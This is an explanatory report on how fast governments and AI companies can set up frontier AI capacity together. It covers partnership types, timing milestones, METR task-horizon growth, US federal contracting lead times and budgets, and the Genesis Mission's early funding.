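# How Fast Governments and Companies Can Build Frontier AI Capacity Together

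## What counts as a partnership for frontier AI, and how is its speed measured?

A partnership for frontier AI is an arrangement in which a government obtains frontier AI from private companies or builds it with them. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the computing needed to train and run them. Private companies train nearly all of these models. Governments control public money, scientific and military data, land, power supplies and access to secure networks, which the work requires or companies want.

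The words "at a given time" matter because the frontier moves quickly. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2024 the company's Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete twelve-hour tasks. A ministry that ordered the best model of March 2024 and started using it two years later would have had working capacity, but not frontier capacity.

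Working capacity here means a model, computer or other system that its intended users can use. A signed contract does not qualify, and neither do installed servers that no analyst has permission to log in to.

### Four kinds of arrangement

In the simplest arrangement, the government buys access to an existing model. The company provides the model, the engineers who maintain it and usually the computers that run it. The government provides money, users, its own data and security rules that the company has to satisfy. The Pentagon's agreements with AI companies are largely of this kind. Since neither side has to invent or build much, most of the delay comes from contracting and security approval.

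A government and a company can also build computing capacity jointly. The company typically supplies chips and the machine's design, and the government supplies a site, electricity and scientists with problems to run. Some of these deals are co-investments, in which the company helps pay for a public facility in return for a share of its use. In GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026), Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, describes its Lux computer as a co-investment. Oak Ridge leases and operates the machine, and provides the data, space, power and cooling. Construction, chip deliveries and grid connections can all delay a project like this, but they don't delay a government that only buys access to a model.

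In a government-led development project, the state sets the goal, pays most of the bill and directs the work, with companies as its contractors. The state brings legal authority and a willingness to take risks that shareholders might refuse, while the companies bring staff, know-how and production lines. The Genesis Mission, a US programme that began with an executive order in November 2025, partly fits this model, since the Energy Department and its laboratories are to build a national platform linking supercomputers, AI systems and quantum technologies. But Energy Secretary Chris Wright said at a 2026 conference that the government would not design or build the biggest new machines. The programme is therefore government-led in its aims but relies on joint building for its hardware.

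The last arrangement is a voluntary agreement without payment. A company might promise early access to a model, safety testing or information, and officials might offer technical advice, knowledge of threats or goodwill. With no tender to run and no budget to secure, the parties can sign within days. They can also back out, or deliver less than the other side hoped for. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026. Such access depends on company policy, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and the opening of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A government that relies on a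 voluntary agreement runs the same risk unless it has legal powers in reserve.

Large programmes often mix these arrangements, so it is better to time each part separately. Otherwise, an agreement signed quickly on one part can easily look like progress on the whole programme.

### Six milestones and one invented project

Suppose a health ministry and an AI company agree to set up a secure computing centre where 10,000 medical researchers will use the company's models on patient records. The dates below are invented, but the definitions also apply to real cases.

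| Milestone | What has to happen | Invented date | Months since announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The parties make the plan public | 1 March 2027 | 0 |
| Signature | Both sides sign an agreement | 1 September 2027 | 6 |
| Money committed | The government or an investor sets aside funds for this project | 1 December 2027 | 9 |
| Security approval | An official formally accepts the risk of running the system | 1 June 2028 | 15 |
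| First use | Some intended users do real work on it | 1 July 2028 | 16 |
| Full capacity | The system reaches the size or number of users in the plan | 1 March 2029 | 24 |

People can give different figures for the same project's speed without getting any date wrong, because they count between different events. The minister can truthfully say that researchers were at work seven months after the money arrived. The company would count ten months from signature, and a journalist would count sixteen from the first press conference. An auditor who waits until all 10,000 researchers have access would get two years. The security office might say that users came in only one month after its approval, which leaves out the nine months between signature and approval.

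The speeds of two projects can be compared only if both are measured between the same two events. The time from announcement to signature mostly measures negotiation, while the time from signature to first use measures how fast a deal becomes something people can work with. A demonstration for visiting politicians does not count as first use. The order of events can also vary. A government may set money aside before choosing a company, or announce a system that is already running.

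Published figures tend to cover early milestones. For example, GovCIO Media reported in May 2026 that the Energy Department had made agreements with 24 companies interested in the Genesis Mission. That figure doesn't show how many of the agreements included funding or would lead to a system in use.

### What a delay costs

An AI system delivered a year late loses a year of use, and if the buyer fixed the model at the start, it also arrives well behind what other organisations and states can by then obtain. A late bridge also loses a year of use, and may cost more in steel, but it works as well as it would have on time. Computers and phones become outdated as AI does, but less severely. AI can change enough within a single budget year to alter which jobs a system can do.

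If a capability doubles at a steady rate, its growth while a buyer waits is:

growth during a delay = 2^(delay / doubling time)

Delay and doubling time must be in the same unit. Dividing the delay by the doubling time gives the number of doublings, so a 12-month delay with a 4-month doubling time gives three doublings, an eightfold increase (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). The table applies the formula at two doubling times to METR's task horizon, which measures the length of tasks an AI model can complete.

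| Delay | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about 1.7 times | about 1.3 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | about 3.3 times |
| 36 months | 512 times | about 35 times |

The seven-month doubling time comes from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and covers the period from 2019. Anthropic puts the more recent figure at roughly four months. The estimate depends heavily on the start date. METR (2026) revised its estimates that January and found doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's three examples, which go from four minutes to twelve hours in about two years, imply a doubling time of a little over three months. Four months is therefore a moderate estimate of recent progress, and seven months is a cautious one.

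### What a task horizon measures

A model's 50% task horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and records how long their successful attempts take, though it relies on estimates for some tasks. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also reports a stricter 80% horizon, which is shorter.

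AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works unattended for two hours. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so the model does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

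The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. METR compares the models with people who are new to the project, such as freelancers, because experienced staff would often be faster. It also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, so a tax office cannot use this curve to estimate how much they would help with taxpayers' letters.

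### Why the 36-month figures predict nothing

Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of twelve hours. Multiplying that by 512 gives 6,144 hours, or about three years of full-time work, while multiplying it by 35 gives roughly ten weeks. Both results assume the same starting point and delay, and differ only in which published growth rate they use. Even a single rate leaves a wide range, since METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days has a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, which over three years gives growth of between about 110 and 1,200 times.

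The measurements are less reliable for long tasks. METR's January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them, and it later warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was partly a response to these problems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks and found continued exponential gains in some capabilities but weaker results where work calls for judgement. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

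Equal proportional increases in AI time horizons may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

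Forecasts over much shorter periods have already gone wrong. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* recounts one made when the best measured horizon was about five hours. Its median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and its 20th percentile was around 15. Claude Opus 4.6 then came out two and a half months after the previous record-holder, with a horizon of about twelve hours.

Growth could be faster than the table assumes. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's study at Anthropic put the company's progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If capability doubled twice as often, the yearly multiple would be squared, so growth of 3.3 times would become about 11 times. However, the study used Anthropic's own benchmark index, not the task horizon, and METR cautioned that the index covers easily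 checked tasks and might overstate real improvement. Anthropic also concedes that the exponential might flatten into an S-curve, though it thinks this unlikely.

Growth in useful work could also be slower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam compared benchmark projections with figures from inside AI companies. He estimated that AI could complete real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and nine minutes at Google with 80% success. He also found that OpenAI's figure had grown much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. Results look better at lower success rates. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March and 35% of tasks twice as long in October. This suggests that the length of task they could complete at those low rates at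 least doubled in seven months. Occasional success on long tasks seems to be growing faster than dependable success. This difference may be specific to messy real work, because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar on METR's own tasks. If dependable success is growing more slowly, a government that needs it would lose less from a delay than the table indicates.

These disputes make little difference for a three-month delay, where the two rates give factors of 1.7 and 1.3. For a one-year delay, three to eight times is a reasonable rough guide to how far the benchmark moves. It doesn't measure lost public value, because an older model that drafts good summaries still drafts them after a better one appears.

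### Fixed purchases and contracts for the current model

How much of this growth a buyer misses depends on what the contract specifies. If an agency signs for a named model and its staff first use it twelve months later, the frontier has moved eightfold by then at the four-month doubling time, and the gap widens for as long as the agency keeps that model. A second agency also loses a year of use, but its contract covers whatever model the company offers when its staff start. If that model is one month old, the gap is 2^(1/4), or about 1.2 times.

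This advantage depends on how fast the agency can approve new versions. If each model needs a three-month security review, the gap rises to about 1.7 times. If the review takes twelve months, the gap returns to eight times, and the clause gains the agency nothing at first use.

A computer falls in between. The buyer fixes the chips when ordering them, but the operators can load newer models later, so the machine becomes outdated more slowly than a contract for one model. It still becomes slow and expensive to run compared with newer machines, and future models may be too large for it. Buyers can reduce these problems by ordering in stages or by signing a lease that requires the owner to replace old chips.

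Flexible contracts are harder to write. The two sides have to agree on a price for models that do not exist yet, and the agency will usually want a right to stay on the old version while its staff test the new one. Negotiating these terms may take up some of the time the contract saves after it is signed.

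## How long does it take a government to sign a contract with an AI company?

A US agency can often order an AI model within weeks if the seller already has a government-wide contract. A new contract worth $50 million or more typically takes about eight months from the request for offers to signature, and the planning before that can take even longer. Several faster routes skip parts of the ordinary process, but the measured time savings are smaller and less certain than advertised.

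The ordinary route follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing. Most data on this route come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

### An ordinary competitive purchase

Suppose a benefits agency wants a language model to summarise claims for its caseworkers. Its staff first write down what the tool must do, for how many people and with what data. This protects the agency from buying a tool just because a company offers it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review that included 13 AI purchases, describes a chatbot that one agency received with its maintenance-tracking software, though it had set no requirement for one. Writing good requirements takes technical knowledge, but officials at all five agencies in the review said they had too little access to data scientists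 and software engineers.

The staff then research the market and plan the purchase. They find out who sells suitable products, whether they can use an existing contract and where the money will come from, and they get their superiors' approval. This step reduces the risk of paying for custom work when a commercial product exists, but it can also be the slowest. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that contracts under the FAR can take two years to award, which they blamed on market research requirements and an approval process that can last up to a year.

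Next, the agency publishes a request for offers, which gives every company the same information about the requirements, contract terms and award criteria. One Pentagon official, in GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), put the average wait for proposals at three to six months, though the official was speaking about weapons programmes.

Evaluators score the proposals against the published factors and check that the prices are reasonable. They may then negotiate and let the companies revise their offers. This stage protects taxpayers from overpaying and bidders from favouritism. White House guidance encourages agencies to test an AI product before they award the contract. Once an official has chosen a winner, both sides sign the contract, which is the signature milestone.

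A losing company can still protest to the agency, to GAO or to the US Court of Federal Claims by arguing that the agency broke the law or departed from its own published criteria. GAO has 100 days to decide. A prompt protest there generally stops work on the contract while GAO decides, unless the agency shows an urgent need. A company that loses at GAO can then go to the court, as happened with NASA's lunar lander contract in 2021. Protests give agencies a reason to follow their own criteria, but they can delay a contract by several months after it seemed settled.

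### Official data on lead time

Procurement lead time is the number of days from the request for offers to the award. It excludes the planning before the request and any protest after the award. Federal contract records contain only the request and award dates, so times for the separate steps mostly come from officials' estimates. The Defense Department built a tracker with 12 milestones for its largest purchases, but GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) found gaps in the tracker's data.

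That report also gives the department's median lead times for awards above $250,000 in fiscal years 2019 to 2022. (US fiscal years run from October to September.)

| Value | New stand-alone contract | Order under an existing contract |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 to under $10 million | 90 days | 18 days |
| $10 million to under $50 million | 132 days | 76 days |
| $50 million to under $250 million | 213 days | 134 days |
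| $250 million or more | 322 days | 129 days |

Orders are quick partly because agencies place them under umbrella contracts that are already signed. Those contracts had a median lead time of 179 days. Lead times also vary widely between buyers. For stand-alone contracts of $250 million or more, the Army's median was 200 days and the Navy's 342.

The department's overall median fell from 41 days in 2019 to 32 in 2022, but nearly four-fifths of the awards were orders. Almost a third of those came from the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies in bulk and often processes orders by computer the same day. For awards of $50 million or more, the median rose from 185 days to 255. At the four-month doubling time used earlier, AI task horizons would grow roughly fourfold in 255 days.

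How long an AI contract takes to sign depends largely on what the government is buying. The median was 25 days for information technology and 137 days for research and development, where it ranged from 102 in the Navy to 247 in the Army. A licence for an existing chatbot resembles an information technology purchase, while a model that a company has to adapt to military sensors is closer to research and development.

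Counting from an earlier event gives longer times. Marine Corps Installations West's *Procurement Administrative Lead Time*, a guide for commercial purchases, counts from the day the contracting office accepts a complete request. It allows 290 days for services worth $10 million to $50 million and a year for anything above that. These are guidelines for planning workloads, so actual purchases may be quicker.

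Figures for civilian agencies are older and less complete. An analysis discussed on Federal News Network found average lead times ranging from 47 days at the Department of Homeland Security to 298 days at the US Agency for International Development. Large technology contracts once took even longer. In 1995, GAO's *Information Technology* reported that those worth $25 million or more took an average of 669 days, and that protests affected the time.

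### Orders from government-wide price lists

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys common goods and services for other agencies, runs a catalogue called the Multiple Award Schedule. GSA approves the vendors and agrees on prices and basic terms with them in advance. An agency that finds a suitable product in the catalogue can order it without inviting bids from the whole market, and can skip much of the negotiation. For larger orders, it normally still has to compare several suppliers.

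GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT products to the schedule in August 2025, as FedScoop reported. On 6 August, GSA (2025) offered ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. Six days later, GSA (2025) announced a Claude offer at the same price for up to a year, including technical help from Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT Enterprise had previously cost $191 per user per year on the schedule, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year.

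A GSA official told FedScoop that agencies had placed more than 120 orders under the AI deals by May 2026, which made the products available to about 3.4 million people. She did not say how many of those people used the products or how long an order took. The best available guide is the military's orders of all kinds, which took a median of 38 days in the Air Force, 49 in the Army and 50 in the Navy.

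The same official later told FedScoop that the AI offers had saved the government $1.4 billion. At $191 each, ChatGPT subscriptions for 3.4 million people would have cost about $650 million, so GSA probably counted several products per person or used higher list prices. It also seems to have assumed that agencies would have paid full price, which many surely would not have.

The $1 price was temporary. In September 2026, GSA announced a new ChatGPT deal under which agencies pay for what they use, at a 50% discount and with no minimum order. GSA's current price list for agency buyers shows a 40% discount on Claude usage until January 2029 and keeps Gemini at $0.47 per agency until February 2027. Agencies could sign quickly at $1 because they had almost nothing to budget for, but when they pay by use, they have to estimate demand and find the money.

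An agency can also lose control over a contract's terms when it has to move quickly. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told GAO that they could not meet their deadlines with a new contract for an AI planning tool, so they used an existing contract. They had wanted the vendor to test the tool after the award in order to improve it, but the contract's terms did not let them require this.

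### Other transactions

An other transaction is an agreement exempt from the FAR, so the two sides can write most of its terms from scratch. The Defense Department uses these agreements mainly for prototypes. The legal definition of a prototype includes a new use of commercial technology for defence, so an existing language model can qualify. In July 2025, the department signed agreements of this kind with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million.

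For a prototype agreement, the law requires at least one of the following:

- A nontraditional defence contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part to a significant extent.
- All the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Industry pays a specified share of the cost.
- A senior procurement official approves the agreement because of exceptional circumstances.

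The first condition is easier to meet than it sounds. "Nontraditional" is a legal category, and GAO lists Microsoft under it.

The department can skip the formal request for proposals, the standard selection procedure and the FAR's cost-accounting rules. Officials can also draft the work statement with a company, whereas in an ordinary competition they have to restrict direct contact while the request is open. Losing bidders have narrower grounds to protest to GAO.

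Award times vary widely. For 18 weapons programmes, officials reported lead times from about one month to 16 months. An earlier GAO sample of 11 prototype agreements ranged from 45 to 370 days, and agreements to develop COVID-19 vaccines took from 27 days to eight months. None of these samples represents all other transaction agreements, and GAO gives no overall median to compare with the one for ordinary contracts.

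Most of the evidence that other transactions save time comes from the people who chose to use them. Space Force officials said that oral presentations and a simpler selection process cut two to three months from the five they had expected. Army officials said that internal reviews were at least two months shorter. These estimates are plausible, but they compare actual agreements with ordinary contracts that nobody tried to award. The department's own guide calls it a myth that other transactions are always faster, because negotiating every term can take longer than accepting standard ones.

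### Commercial solutions openings

The Defense Innovation Unit, which the Pentagon set up in 2015 to bring in commercial technology, developed a competition called a commercial solutions opening for companies that would not normally write a long government proposal. The unit publishes a problem instead of a detailed specification, and companies first answer with short proposals. It invites the most promising companies to pitch, then negotiates a prototype agreement with one or more of them. The agreement is an other transaction, so the same legal conditions apply.

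The process aims to produce an award within 60 to 90 days. ExecutiveGov (2023), citing the unit's annual report, reported that the average in fiscal year 2022 was 142 business days, or about 200 calendar days. The unit received 1,636 proposals for 36 solicitations, about 45 each, and reviewing them may account for some of the delay.

The unit's 81 prototype awards that year averaged about $2.5 million. The Defense Department's median lead time was 90 days for a new stand-alone contract under $10 million and 137 days for research and development. The comparison is rough because a few very slow awards can raise an average time without changing the median, and the unit may have started counting from a different event. Still, the 2022 figure does not support the idea that an opening is faster than an ordinary contract of similar size.

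The unit has better evidence that it attracts new suppliers. Its director, Doug Beck, told the House Armed Services Committee that it had made 531 prototype awards to 411 companies. Over 91% of them were nontraditional contractors, and 32% were first-time vendors. A government that wants to work with AI companies outside the traditional defence industry might reasonably accept a slower award in return.

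### Awards without competition

US law generally requires full and open competition for contracts. Agencies can award a contract without it if only one source can meet the need, if the need is unusually urgent, or if another statutory exception applies. They then have no rival proposals to compare, but they still have to establish a fair price, and they usually have to write a justification and get it approved.

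Contract awards without competition are common. In fiscal year 2024, civilian agencies awarded 84% of their contract spending through competition, but the Defense Department awarded only about 56% that way, according to GAO's *Governmentwide Contracting* (2025).

Contracts awarded without competition are not always faster to sign. In fiscal year 2022, the department's median lead time was 35 days without competition and 31 with it. New stand-alone contracts worth $50 million or more took 207 days without competition and 262 with it, but the year before, they took 268 days without competition and 235 with it. Officials also complete the justification for skipping competition before they request an offer, so lead time excludes this extra step.

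The benefits an agency gives up by skipping competition are harder to measure than the days it saves. The Congressional Research Service credits competition with lower prices, better quality, more innovation and public trust that companies win contracts on merit. Only a few companies make the leading frontier AI models, so a competition may attract few extra bidders. It can still affect the price, and an agency that never compares models may not find out that a cheaper one would do the job.

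### From prototype to production without a new competition

After an ordinary research contract produces a working system, the government may have to hold another competition before it can buy more. Other transactions can avoid this. If companies competed for the prototype agreement and the winner completes the prototype successfully, the department may award that company the production work directly, through either a second other transaction or an ordinary contract. A company that ignores a small prototype opportunity may therefore miss a much larger production contract later.

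In February 2025, GAO reported that the Defense Innovation Unit had made 450 prototype awards by the end of fiscal year 2023. The unit said that 51% of its completed prototypes had moved into production. Sixty-two had done so, which implies about 120 completed prototypes, so the 51% leaves out most of the 450 awards. Defense Daily reported that 10 of the unit's products moved to military users in 2023, although it made a record 90 awards that year. In 2022, 17 products had moved to users.

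Only two of the 18 large weapons programmes that GAO examined planned to use the shortcut. Ten had moved or planned to move to ordinary contracts for further development before production, two would field successive prototypes, and four had not decided. Officials said that complex hardware often needs more testing, new factories and maintenance plans after the prototype, and that the shortcut suits smaller software projects better.

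Even for software, a quick production award may not put a system into use quickly. In 2018, the Pentagon signed a prototype agreement for a computer system for background checks on government staff and contractors, which it planned to have fully running in 2019. After several delays, it awarded a production agreement in 2021, and by April 2025 it had committed $324 million to that agreement.

### Weak records and reduced transparency

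How often prototypes lead to production across the whole department is unknown. The department committed over $16 billion to prototype agreements and $2 billion to production agreements in fiscal year 2024, but the second figure leaves out prototypes that went into production under ordinary contracts. The department asks its offices to report those contracts by hand. GAO checked the 48 listed in the report for fiscal year 2023 and found that only seven were correctly reported. Most of the remaining 41 were other transaction agreements.

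The records are also unclear about who gets the money. About half of the prototype spending from 2021 to 2024 went through consortia, groups of companies and universities that a management organisation runs for the government. In 395 of the 2,431 relevant records that GAO checked, the department named the consortium's manager as the company doing the work. The department reported that 94% of its spending on other transactions went to agreements with significant participation by nontraditional contractors, but it does not know how much those contractors received. A nontraditional contractor could be supplying a single component to a traditional arms manufacturer.

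Other transactions can also leave the government less protected. Under the FAR, the government can end a contract on its own authority but the contractor generally cannot, whereas some other transaction agreements let either side withdraw. The FAR may also require companies to supply cost data and follow federal accounting standards. One official who had signed a production agreement thought these requirements would have got the government a better deal under an ordinary contract.

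Defence officials replied that they had left a data field out of the 2023 request by mistake, and they restored it the following year. The department also accepted GAO's recommendations to track production contracts and consortium members properly. Officials argued that flexible terms let them change a project as they learned more and bring in companies that have no government-approved accounting system. They pointed out that most of the weapons programmes return to ordinary contracts for production, when the sums are largest.

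The argument about newcomers is persuasive for the Defense Innovation Unit, which can count its first-time vendors. It is hard to assess for the whole department without knowing how much money reached newcomers. Flexible agreements also need experienced officials to write them, and one part of the department had turned down requests for production agreements because it had too few of these officials.

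### The 2025 reforms and their results so far

In April 2025, President Trump ordered a rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) that would keep only what the law requires or what serves simplicity, effective purchasing or national interests. Agencies began using new text through their own guidance before the formal rules were ready. Several formal proposals followed on 23 June 2026, with comments due a month later, according to Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026). *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) continues to progress* (Perry and McCabe, 2026) explains that the proposals use plainer language, move detailed procedures into guidance and raise some approval thresholds.

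The proposals would also change bid protests. PolicyRisk's *Revolutionary Trilogy Continues With FAR Simplification* summarises a version in which companies that ask for an independent review within the agency could see a redacted copy of its final evaluation and add new grounds for complaint. Seeing the evaluation might persuade some losing bidders that the decision was fair, but it might also lead others to raise more objections.

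GSA has published some early results. Jeff Koses reports in *Cutting Red Tape, Strengthening Results* that GSA compared three vendors and bought an analytics service for about $2 million in 21 days. That is quick but not unprecedented. In fiscal years 2019 to 2022, the median lead time for military orders under $10 million was 35 days in the Air Force, 47 in the Army and 48 in the Navy. On a $60 million technology purchase for the Pentagon's AI office, replacing a long written plan with an oral one saved about four weeks, but during planning, which lead-time data does not cover. GSA picked these examples itself, and they do not show how long a typical purchase takes under the new rules.

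The Pentagon's reforms rely more on routes outside the FAR. In March 2025, the Defense Secretary made other transactions the default for programmes on the department's software acquisition track, and in April the president ordered the department to prefer them more widely. Nine months after the March order, GovWin IQ's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025) found no real increase in the use of other transactions and commercial solutions openings, or in spending on them. Both could rise as older programmes end and officials gain experience. The finding does not cover how quickly officials sign agreements through these routes.

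Another order, from March 2025, directed agencies to buy more of their common goods and services through GSA. Agencies then slowed new awards and spent more on existing contracts in fiscal year 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *IT Buying Consolidation Slows Use of Governmentwide Contracts* (2026). The shift should eventually help agencies whose needs fit an existing contract, because placing an order under one is quicker than awarding a new contract, but it does little for agencies that need something new.

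Meanwhile, the government is adding rules for AI. A GSA contract clause on protecting data in language models took effect on 19 October 2026 (Covington, 2026), and companies must comply with it in contracts involving such models. The protection may well be worth having, but it gives the government and the company one more thing to settle.

Nobody has yet published a before-and-after comparison of lead times for AI contracts. In April 2026, GAO judged it too soon to tell which ways of buying AI work best. It also found that the four agencies whose purchases it had studied in depth were not systematically recording what they learned, though all four agreed to start.

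## How do budgets and divided authority delay a partnership?

US officials generally may not sign a contract until Congress has provided money for it, so a fast contracting route is of little use to a programme without a budget. A new programme can easily wait two years for its budget. An agency can start earlier if it redirects money it already has or accepts contributions from companies. The Energy Department has done both for the Genesis Mission, its programme to apply AI to science.

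### From an agency's request to money it can spend

Work on a federal budget starts more than a year before the fiscal year it covers. For the year that began on 1 October 2026, agencies would normally have drafted their plans in spring 2025 and sent them to the White House budget office that September. The budget office usually replies in late November, often with cuts, and the president then sends Congress a combined request. The request is legally due in early February, but presidents often send it late.

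Committees in the House and Senate turn the request into 12 appropriations bills, each funding a group of agencies. After both chambers pass a bill and the president signs it, the budget office releases the money in portions. The agency can then commit it through contracts and grants.

Suppose an Energy Department official had proposed a new programme in November 2025. The budget request for fiscal year 2027 was nearly finished, so the proposal would normally have gone into the request for fiscal year 2028, which starts in October 2027. Even if Congress had approved it in full and on time, the official would have waited 23 months for the money. White House support can shorten the wait by getting a late idea into a request that is almost complete.

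Congress rarely passes appropriations on time. The president signed the Energy Department's fiscal 2026 appropriations on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026).

### What a continuing resolution forbids

When the annual spending bills are late, Congress usually passes a stopgap law called a continuing resolution. It funds agencies at roughly the previous year's level and normally forbids them to start any project or activity that wasn't funded the year before. For the Pentagon, it typically also bars higher production rates and new multiyear purchases. These limits stop agencies from starting work that Congress might reject in the final bill.

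An existing research programme can continue and often award new grants, but it has to wait for any planned funding increase. A new office with no earlier budget gets no money unless Congress writes an exception. The White House asked for several exceptions in November 2026, including $5 billion for missile defence and more than $21 billion for two submarine programmes, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*.

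### Eight months from order to first selections

Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* notes that Genesis had no defined budget when President Trump created it by executive order. But a series of announcements soon followed.

| Date | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Trump signs the order | 0 |
| 10 December 2025 | The Energy Department announces over $320 million in awards | 16 |
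| 18 December 2025 | The department announces agreements with 24 organisations | 24 |
| 9 February 2026 | The department launches a consortium with industry | 77 |
| 17 March 2026 | The department announces a $293 million call for proposals | 113 |
| 22 July 2026 | The department selects the first 278 projects from the call | 240 |

The December awards came 16 days after the order, but officials must have started work on them earlier. The awards included 51 projects in robotics and AI, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025), and no department could run a competition for that many projects in 16 days.

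The 24 agreements committed the signatories to little. PYMNTS's *24 Companies Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among them. According to insideHPC's *Genesis Mission*, all 24 organisations had either expressed interest or already had relevant projects with the department, and they signed memorandums of understanding. Such memorandums usually record intentions and don't oblige either side to spend money.

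The March call is a better test of speed. In slides for applicants, the Department of Energy offered small teams $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months and large teams $6 million to $15 million over three years. It selected the first projects in July, 127 days after announcing the call, which is close to the military's median of 137 days for research contracts. But the military's figure measures the time to a signed award, and these projects still had to go through negotiations. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) warns that selection is not a commitment to provide funding and that the department may withdraw a selection for any reason, so the July date does not count as the money-committed milestone.

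### How much of the money was new

Little of the early money was new. Most of it came from the department's regular appropriations or its laboratories' own research funds, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis from the Washington think tank IFP. Some came from a budget law that Congress passed in July 2025, before Genesis existed. That law provided $150 million for civilian work on AI for science and $115 million for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. Even if all $265 million went into the December awards and the March call, it would cover only 43% of their combined $613 million.

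The December package included $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific computing programme that dates from 2001. In his notes on Genesis, the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood says he believes the department took the $293 million out of its offices' research budgets, relabelled it as Genesis money and made the offices compete to get it back. This is one specialist's understanding of the accounts, but it fits IFP's description.

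Relabelled money can still fund new work, and Genesis avoided a long wait for a budget by using it. However, the research that would otherwise have received the money loses that funding.

The largest pledges came later, and they are hard to compare with appropriations:

| Source | Amount | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | Over $5 billion | Research awards, funding calls, datasets and facilities |
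| Companies | About $2.5 billion | Computing, access to models, usage credits and other support |
| 2025 budget law | $265 million | Appropriations for AI-for-science work, made before Genesis |

The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) does not break the funding down by agency. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. The $5 billion is therefore largely redirected from existing or expected agency budgets.

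In July, the Department of Energy (2026) counted more than $800 million in company pledges. By 8 October, 11 companies had promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). A credit lets researchers use a company's computers or models up to a stated value. If the company counts credits at its retail prices, providing them costs it less than that value. The department cannot spend credits on salaries or buildings.

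### The rejected $1.2 billion

In April 2026, the White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. The office would run Genesis and support several AI supercomputers, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Because the office received no money in 2026, a continuing resolution would normally delay its funding.

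Official accounts differ on where the money would have come from. The Congressional Research Service traces it to unspent funds from the 2021 infrastructure law. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* describes it as a reallocation from the Office of Science, the department's main funder of basic research. The request did propose cutting the Office of Science by $1.1 billion. Together, the two offices would have received about $8.34 billion, only 1% more than the Office of Science alone received in 2026.

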